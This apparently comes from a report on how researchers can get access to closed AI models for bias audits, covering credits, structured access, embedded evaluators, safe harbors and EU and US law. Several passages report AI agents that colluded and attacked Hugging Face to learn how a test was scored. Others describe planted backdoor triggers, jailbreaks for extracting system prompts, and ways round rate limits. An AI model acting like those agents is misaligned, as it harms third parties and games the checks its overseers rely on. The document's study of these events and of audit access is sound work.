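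A study the size of Vohra and Ravikiran's, with 40,726 requests, would fit within $1,000 if each request cost no more than about 2.5 cents. The same amount would cover the 1.7 million medical answers that Omar and colleagues collected only if each cost less than 0.06 cents. The wait for credits can also be a problem. Granted AI reports that OpenAI reviews applications every three months and takes up to four weeks to credit the winners. A researcher who just missed a review could wait about four months, which is longer than the notice OpenAI gave before shutting down GPT-4o in its API.

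Anthropic has run a similar program for research on AI safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), so a researcher who wanted to study hiring bias would have to argue that the work counts as safety research. Google has offered credits to academics who work with Gemini. All of these programs give researchers black-box access. The company shares nothing confidential, so it has little reason to ask for a say in what they publish.

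Two other OpenAI programs come closer to what a bias researcher might want. The company's safety fellowship lists ethics among its priority areas and provides a stipend, mentors and credits, but no access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Applicants to OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange* must say on the form whether their project needs approved usage data from ChatGPT or the API. OpenAI used this kind of data in its study of users' names, which nobody outside the company could repeat. An economist studying whether ChatGPT suggests lower salaries to women might have a chance of getting it, but OpenAI would decide whether the question fits the program and what data to release.

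### Running experiments without holding the weights

A researcher can study a model's internal values without receiving the weights. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and offers an interface that returns chosen internal values or runs approved experiments.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, already lets researchers run experiments remotely on open-weight models. A researcher writes a short program that specifies a model, an input and the layers to read or change. The project's servers run the program on their copy of the model and send back the requested values. Someone with a laptop can experiment on a model such as the largest Llama 3.1, whose 405 billion parameters need more hardware than most university groups own. Meta has already published those weights,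 so it doesn't matter if the returned values reveal something about them.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that log-probabilities can reveal a closed model's size and design, and that someone who sees enough internal values might reconstruct some of the weights. A developer could lower this risk by returning only final results. For example, its server could run the whole steering audit of loan decisions and report only the 11 rates of bad-credit predictions, one for each steering strength.

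Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which also cover documents and time. They designed these levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. The last column of the table applies the levels to bias testing.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Possible use in a bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The model before release; versions from different points in training; a version that doesn't refuse requests; the model's full reasoning; filters that can be turned off; the system prompt; at least 20 working days | Find out which stage of training, instruction or filter produces a gap |
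| AL2 (grey-box) | Also log-probabilities; control over how the software picks each token; further training on the evaluator's own data; details of the developer's test methods | Measure small gaps with fewer queries; check whether a suppressed preference comes back |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also all internal values, with the power to change them; the filters themselves; a detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; more than 20 working days | Neutralize race inside the model and see whether a gap disappears; look for name tests in the training data |

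AL1, the lowest level, is labeled "black-box," but it would give a bias auditor much of what outside hiring studies have lacked. The auditor could test the overcorrection theory directly by comparing versions of the model from different points in training. Turning off the filters would help separate the model's behavior from the product's.

Companies have often given evaluators less access. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had one week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. They also doubt that one kind of access can replace another, although Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries could replace access to a model's internals when the auditor already knew which gap to measure.

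### Sealed hardware

Structured access still requires the auditor to trust that the developer's server ran the right experiment on the right model. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer's hardware, reduces the need for that trust. It hides data even from the machine's owner and produces a signed record of the software it ran. The developer loads the weights and the auditor loads the test applications. Neither can see what the other has loaded, and only the agreed results come out.

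A developer that can't see the applications can't tamper with the model's answers to a name test or train its next model on the questions. The auditor would still need evidence that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use.

The main drawbacks of enclaves are slower computation and extra effort. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them for large computations. A matched-pair test would be one of the less demanding uses because it needs only the model's ordinary answers, but the whole model still has to run inside the protected hardware.

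### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI gave outside researchers deeper access after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises.

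METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered seven specific questions and a period that OpenAI chose. The researchers' first visit lasted two days. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice with more material, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

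METR accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, 400 times the maximum a bias researcher can get from the Researcher Access Program. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR could describe the scope and terms, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the removals noted in the report.

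The researchers also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. METR says this concern influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A bias auditor who depended on a developer for future invitations would face the same pressure.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident became public, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said so first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

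Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published a letter with conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the letter asked for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as an internal assessor. It also asked that they be free to publish, able to reach the company's board and safe from retaliation. The letter called for evaluators with different specialities at each company, which would leave room for someone who studies bias.

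Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argued that evaluators need to see more than the finished model. Its 2026 paper, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, points out that the Hugging Face incident arose well before outsiders usually test a model. The same argument applies to bias that arises in training, which a test of the finished model can measure but not trace to its source.

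### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. Their subject is alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will study | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
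| Goodfire | How to monitor and debug training by looking at model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

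The publication terms improve on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with people who test models before release. One required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. The confidentiality rule in another did not cover results from models already available to the public. OpenAI said its reviews covered confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results. But a right of approval would let a company delay an embarrassing paper while the two sides argued over its accuracy.

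Under the new terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, a right that its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit has editorial control, subject to redactions, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce will also disclose which requests for more access OpenAI refused.

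Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scope was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

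OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce agrees with the critics' main point that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and considers the four assessors good choices, but thinks the program falls short of the pledge.

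Permission to talk to staff may not be enough if staff are afraid to talk. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI's decision to fire them, and how it handled the firing, left former colleagues afraid to work as openly as before. All three worked on safety, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. Their letter gives one side of a dispute, but the problem it describes would also affect a bias audit. An employee may know that a team removed a test because the results looked bad, which an auditor couldn't learn from the model's answers to prompts.

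### Where this leaves bias

Bias was not a stated subject of any of the four assessments or of the Hugging Face inquiry. Bias researchers can get credits, but the desks have gone to people who study whether models deceive their developers or escape their control. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, has also narrowed its focus. The 2025 edition addressed bias, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

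| Arrangement | What a bias researcher could do | Who decides on access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| API credits | Run matched-pair tests on released models | The developer chooses among applicants | The researcher, within the API's terms of use |
| Testing before release, on OpenAI's 2025 terms | Test early versions, if OpenAI extended the program to bias | OpenAI | OpenAI, through written approval |
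| Embedded assessment, on OpenAI's 2026 terms | Compare stages of training and read internal records, if OpenAI added bias to the scope | OpenAI | The assessor, after OpenAI's redactions |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Read and change the internal values of open-weight models | The project | The researcher |
| Downloaded open weights | Run, alter and retrain the model | Nobody, once the weights are public | The researcher |

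This split is defensible because an auditor can measure most group gaps from outputs, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could have reconstructed what its agents did to Hugging Face. But some questions about bias need inside access. Apollo's team will see training data, records of changes to training, and model versions from different stages. A bias auditor with the same material could find out whether GPT-5.4-mini's near-zero gap in hiring tests came from training on such tests.

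OpenAI has also used a less demanding form of review that would work for bias testing. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it had outside reviewers examine the methods and results of its tests of how dangerous someone could make the models by training them further. The reviewers recommended changes over several weeks, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest. For a bias score based on private chats, reviewers could check how OpenAI sampled the chats and instructed the grader, and ask for results on political questions alone.

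### Small analog models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, propose in *Position* that the law require developers to release a smaller "analog" of each frontier model, with openly licensed weights. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the original, or 5 to 50 billion for a model with a trillion. Developers would train it on the same data and then on the original's outputs, and release it one to three months after the original.

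They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including $70,053 for 5,700 hours of processor time to train it. That looks far too low if the analog is trained on all the same data as the original. Meta reported using about 1.46 million processor hours to train Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, which would cost about $18 million at the same hourly price. A developer could save most of that by training the analog on a fraction of the data, but tests on the analog would then be less reliable evidence about the original.

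The evidence that findings carry over between models comes from steering vectors. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger for harmful behavior in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. After they translated the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate in those models fell from about 100% to under 5%. Another team moved vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. These results make it plausible that a tool built on an analog would work on a larger model. However, neither team tested group bias, and the models they used are tiny compared with today's closed ones.

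The size of a group gap may not carry over from a small analog to the larger model. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, the gap in favor of Black applicants was far larger in Llama-3.1-8B than in Llama-3.3-70B, though the two also differ in version. The original study of dialect found that larger models showed less open prejudice and more hidden prejudice, so a small analog might overstate the larger model's open prejudice and understate its hidden prejudice. An analog trained on the larger model's outputs might resemble it more closely than the two Llamas resemble each other. A developer could check this by running the same matched pairs on both models and publishing both gaps.

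### Open weights as a remedy

Open weights solve the access problem completely when the system being tested uses the open model itself. If an employer screens applicants with gpt-oss-120b, an auditor can download the same weights, keep them for years and repeat every test. An employer that wants a system outsiders can inspect could choose an open model, though that model would be a few months behind the best closed ones.

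But gpt-oss is a poor stand-in for OpenAI's closed models. Gao and colleagues gave the same hiring prompt to gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released seven months apart. Neither had a detectable racial gap, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted six times as many applicants. The open model also slightly favored women, while the closed one had no detectable gap by sex. An auditor who had tested only the open model could not have known that its result for race roughly matched the closed model's but its result for sex did not.

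Auditors can still use findings from gpt-oss to decide what to test on ChatGPT. If neutralizing race inside gpt-oss removes its preference for members of a certain alumni group, an auditor can test ChatGPT for the same preference with ordinary matched pairs. The finding about ChatGPT then rests on ChatGPT's own answers, so it doesn't depend on how similar the two models are inside.

### Why companies hold back, and the replies

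Theft is the most serious of the companies' concerns, because anyone who copies the weights has the product. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work through an interface or on site, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. Companies would reduce the risk further by giving evaluators temporary accounts, logging everything they do and limiting their access to what the task requires. Ordinary customers already pose some of the same risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use a public API to copy a model's abilities or extract some of its training data.

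Trade secrets are harder to protect, since an evaluator who learns a training method at one company will still know it when visiting a competitor. Confidentiality agreements help, and so does limiting what evaluators request. A bias auditor comparing two stages of training needs each version's answers to a set of résumés, but doesn't need to know how the developer got from one version to the other. The auditor also doesn't need a version that will help with a cyberattack, one of the main dangers Charnock and colleagues discuss.

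Chats and training data can contain names and medical details, so privacy is a good reason not to hand them over. It is a weaker reason to refuse all checks on them, because the developer can run an auditor's analysis itself and return only totals, as long as it withholds totals for very small groups.

Granting access also takes up staff time, as METR's inquiry did at OpenAI during what METR calls "an unusually busy period". Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and adopting standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate everything afresh. They also argue that because companies often volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. But the companies set the limits of those assessments themselves, so their willingness to volunteer doesn't support that conclusion about wider access.

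Charnock and colleagues also mention the risk that worrying model behavior could become public and damage the company's reputation. For bias, this may be the strongest deterrent, because a documented racial gap could also become evidence in a discrimination case against the developer or its customers. Enclaves and confidentiality agreements can protect the weights, but no safeguard can remove this risk without hiding the audit's findings.

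## Legal protection for auditors and legal rights to access

Researchers can test a model without an invitation if anyone can pay to use it. But the developer sets the terms of use and can close a researcher's account at any time, including after an embarrassing finding. Researchers have therefore asked for legal protection when they test models, and for a right to see material that developers keep private.

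### What the terms of service forbid

Anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, a contract that usually includes a policy on forbidden uses. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's terms for individual users banned automatic extraction of the chatbot's output and getting around its safety measures or rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send. Anthropic's consumer terms banned bots and scripts unless the user had an API key. Google's terms banned jailbreaking (wording a prompt to get past a model's safeguards) except in Google's own testing programs. Companies revise these terms often, so an auditor should save a copy of the version in force when the study starts.

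An ordinary matched-pair test through an API breaks none of these rules, because APIs are meant for automated requests. Testing through the website is riskier, since using a script to enter thousands of questions into ChatGPT violates the terms. Testing whether a model will write racist jokes may violate the usage policy even through the API. An auditor who spreads requests over several accounts, so that the developer can't recognize the test and doctor the answers, may look like someone evading a ban.

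In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge how often the companies were at fault. In the one case it describes, the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees.

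If a developer suspends a research team's account halfway through a study, the team loses the rest of its sample and can't repeat its control prompts. If the developer retires the model before the team wins an appeal, nobody can finish the test. The team may also need the account for other work, which gives it a reason to avoid sensitive subjects. Longpre and colleagues warn that researchers might choose milder topics because they can't predict how companies will react. They base this on informal conversations with colleagues, and acknowledge that these leave out anyone who was too worried to start.

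### The risk of a lawsuit

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization. Longpre and colleagues worry that a developer could use it against researchers, but the risk seems low for ordinary bias audits. In 2020, a federal court found in Sandvig v. Barr that academics who planned to test job websites for discrimination with fake profiles would not commit a crime under the act by violating the sites' terms. The next year, the Supreme Court read the act narrowly in Van Buren v. United States. In 2022, the Justice Department said that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, and that creating fictional accounts on hiring websites was not enough on its own to justify charges.

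A developer could still sue an auditor for breach of contract, though it would struggle to show that a few thousand paid requests had caused it any loss. It could also close the auditor's account, which costs less than suing, and none of these decisions prevents that.

### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Supporters, including the security company HackerOne, wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too.

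In the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation*, the Register called the research socially important and said it probably didn't infringe copyright. She still advised refusing the exemption. After considering three barriers the researchers had described, she concluded that section 1201 was not what hindered their work.

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
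|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Open a new account after a ban, or use a colleague's | The researcher enters valid login details, and most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention |
| Rate limits | Wait longer between requests, or send them from different internet addresses | A limit tells users to slow down but doesn't require a key or code, and waiting complies with it |
| Filters, system prompts and safety training | Reword the prompt | The system handles the new prompt like any other, and countless prompts get through anyway |

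The Register added that she wasn't approving of new accounts opened after a ban, only saying that section 1201 didn't cover them.

Supporters of an exemption from the ban on circumventing copyright protection systems cited a jailbreaking study in which researchers limited their tests of Baidu's chatbot Ernie because repeated attempts led to suspension. The Register of Copyrights accepted this as evidence that account controls hinder research, but not that copyright law does. An exemption would not have stopped Baidu from suspending anyone. The Register also feared that granting an exemption would imply that research without one was illegal. The Librarian of Congress followed her advice and denied the exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024).

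The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a hidden system prompt would count as circumvention, and it supported an exemption. An auditor who tricks a chatbot into revealing its instructions, to check whether they cause different results for different groups, therefore faces more legal uncertainty than one who only asks it to assess job applicants.

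Some supporters were fairly pleased with the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the finding that common research techniques don't violate section 1201. This reading is reasonable, but courts don't have to follow the Register's view, and she called parts of the evidence thin.

She also invited researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself was the obstacle. The next round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office has grouped the new petitions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. AI researchers can gain an exemption in this round only if one of the ten classes covers their work, and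 a developer could close their accounts even if they gain one.

### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to punish good-faith research. Their proposal covers research on any flaw in a model, including outputs that the usage policy forbids, so it would protect bias audits.

The legal half of the proposal is a promise by the developer not to sue researchers. The developer would treat the research as authorized under the anti-hacking law, bring no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms of service that forbid the tests. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was done in good faith. Longpre and colleagues say the developer must not be the only judge of good faith. In early 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's promises to security researchers left that judgment to the companies themselves.

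The technical half of the proposal protects researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, offer an appeals process that outsiders can follow, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to limit research just because the results might hurt the company. Longpre and colleagues note that a promise not to sue doesn't prevent a suspension, and the Register of Copyrights quoted this point when she refused the copyright exemption.

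Developers could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each institution would get its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. However, a developer could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. An appeals process would avoid that problem, but it would help researchers only after they had lost access.

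### People who would abuse the protection

The obvious objection is that someone trying to get instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, not on what they called themselves. Researchers would have to:

- test only the systems the developer had listed
- report any flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
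- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users
- leave other people's data alone, and stop, report it and delete their copies if they came across any

Someone who broke these rules would lose the protection, and the promise would not cover crimes.

This answers the objection to legal protection well, because a court can examine a person's conduct afterwards. It works less well for protecting accounts, because a developer that sees suspicious requests has to decide at once whether to block them, and learning later that the user lied won't undo the harm. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is telling researchers from people posing as them, so they suggest approval in advance. For most bias audits the objection is weak, because a request to rate two cover letters is harmless whoever sends it.

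The 90-day delay before publication makes less sense for bias than for security. A delay gives a company time to fix a security flaw before criminals can use it, but criminals gain little from knowing that a model gives dialect speakers lower scores. The delay could also prevent replication. If a company gives only three months' notice before shutting down a model, as with GPT-4o, a researcher who reports a flaw on the day of the notice could publish only around the time the model becomes unavailable.

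### Flaw reports and the 2026 version

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, along with programs at each developer to receive the reports and protect the people who send them. It also proposed a shared system for passing reports on, because several companies' models often have the same flaw. Such a system would suit reports of dialect bias, which researchers have found in models from many developers.

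In a security report, one transcript can be enough to show that a model reveals a password, but a gap in how a model treats two groups only appears across many pairs of prompts. A bias report should therefore include the prompts, the number of pairs, the size of the gap with its confidence interval, and the size of gap that chance alone would produce.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend safe harbors to both governments and companies, as part of a larger plan for independent audits of the leading developers. The safe harbors would protect good-faith research and auditing only if the auditor follows established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", presumably meaning that nobody is responsible for the harm if an audit goes wrong.

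Their condition would make it easier to exclude careless auditors, but it could also exclude careful ones. A graduate student can follow the rules that Longpre and colleagues propose, but might lose protection if "established best practices" came to mean the procedures of an accredited auditing firm. That is a real possibility, because Brundage and colleagues separately recommend an accreditation program for auditors. Bias also isn't one of their four risk categories, though it could fall under unintended behavior, which includes errors that harm users.

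### What companies have adopted

OpenAI was the first company to respond to the 2024 proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbor from security research to "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues say the scope remained somewhat unclear, and a team studying hiring bias would have to ask OpenAI whether its work counted as safety research.

As of February 2025, no major developer offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research that any organization can adopt instead of writing its own. CyberScoop describes it as covering unintended behaviors and outputs that can affect security, so a racial gap in salary advice might not qualify. The framework protects researchers only once the company that runs the system adopts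 it.

The strongest commitment from several large developers is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the outside evaluators they admit under the code, provided the evaluators follow rules similar to those above. A signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, much less than the usual 90 days in security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused. But the promise covers work on "systemic" risks, a category that mostly excludes bias audits.

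### Data rights under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives academics the clearest legal right to a company's private data. Under Article 40, researchers can apply for data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator decides on the application, so the company can't simply refuse. The company can object that the request endangers security or trade secrets, but must then propose another way to meet it.

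Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU. Under this act, these risks include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, so an academic who studies bias can qualify. The detailed rules for applications took effect on 29 October 2025.

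The Digital Services Act was written for social networks, online shops and search engines, and at the start of 2026 the Commission had not designated any standalone chatbot under it. The Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT's search feature, for which OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers should check the current list of designated services before they apply for data, because Article 40 covers only services on that list.

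Grok is a partial exception because it answers users publicly on X, a designated platform. A separate part of Article 40 gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to a platform's public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. One of its objections was that X's terms barred researchers from collecting public posts automatically. A developer that uses its terms of service to keep researchers out can therefore break EU law, but only on a designated service and only for the data the act covers.

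Article 40 also covers only access to data and doesn't give researchers permission to run experiments. Records of real chats could show whether dialect speakers get shorter answers, but those users may also ask different questions. Researchers would still need a matched-pair test to tell whether the dialect or the questions explain the difference.

### Inspection powers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the Digital Services Act, but it gives its powers to the Commission. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer is complying if it lacks the information to judge. It can demand access through an API or by other means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. Developers have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them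 with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Academics can't demand an evaluation, but the Office could appoint them to carry one out. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a risk. Researchers outside the panel can send in their findings, but the Office doesn't have to act on them.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for developers to comply. Signatories agree to give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, to the models' reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards. That could help a bias auditor see what a model writes when it isn't refusing. But each developer selects the evaluators using criteria it publishes, and the access is for studying systemic risks. The code names four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over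 AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a bias researcher could make a case for access, which the developer could accept or reject.

### City, state and federal rules in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of employers' hiring tools, but not of the models underlying them. The employer has to arrange the audit and publish a summary. Academics can read the summary but can't demand access to the tool or the data. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that only 18 of the 391 employers it checked had posted audit reports. The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

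California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the state. Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and that it didn't require OpenAI to report even its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A model that gave Black patients worse advice would be unlikely to trigger a report unless someone was seriously harmed.

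Congress has not passed a law giving researchers access to closed models. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These powers would go to officials who look for severe dangers, so a university team studying bias would probably gain little from them directly. The federal order on ideological neutrality similarly lets agencies, not academics, ask vendors for bias tests.

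### A university team tests a chatbot for dialect bias

Suppose a team at a German university wants to know whether ChatGPT gives worse advice to people who write in Bavarian dialect than to those who write in standard German. Without any special permission, the researchers can write 300 questions in both varieties and send each version through the API five times, for a total of 3,000 requests.

They would also like to test the website, which most people use, but its terms forbid scripts. They could still type 100 pairs by hand in under seven hours, at two minutes a chat, but a test that small couldn't find modest bias. If the two answers in a pair differed in quality as often as the decisions did in the earlier hiring example (12.4% of pairs), the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 10 percentage points.

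The table shows what the team could get beyond those tests.

| What the team wants | Rule that might help | What the team gets |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance that OpenAI won't close its account | OpenAI's safe harbor | Some protection, if OpenAI agrees that dialect bias is a safety topic |
| Records of real chats in dialect | Digital Services Act, Article 40 | A right to apply, if the Commission has designated the service |
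| Versions from before and after safety training | AI Act and code of practice | No right of its own; the AI Office can demand access, and OpenAI can choose to admit the team |
| Audit results for a New York employer's tool built on the model | Local Law 144 | A published summary by sex and by race or ethnicity, with nothing on dialect |
| Access under a US federal law | The three proposals in Congress | Nothing, since none has passed |

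The choice of dialect affects the team's chances under Article 40. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on language or social origin, and Bavarian speakers live in the EU, so bias against them fits the act's definition of a systemic risk. To study African American English, the team would have to explain how the bias affects people in Europe. An American university could also apply, but it would have to explain the same thing.

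Before starting, the team should ask OpenAI in writing whether its safe harbor covers the study, and keep the reply. It should also send both versions of each question close together. If OpenAI suspends the account after 1,800 requests, the team will have about 180 complete pairs with all their repeats, instead of 300 answers in one variety and only part of the other.
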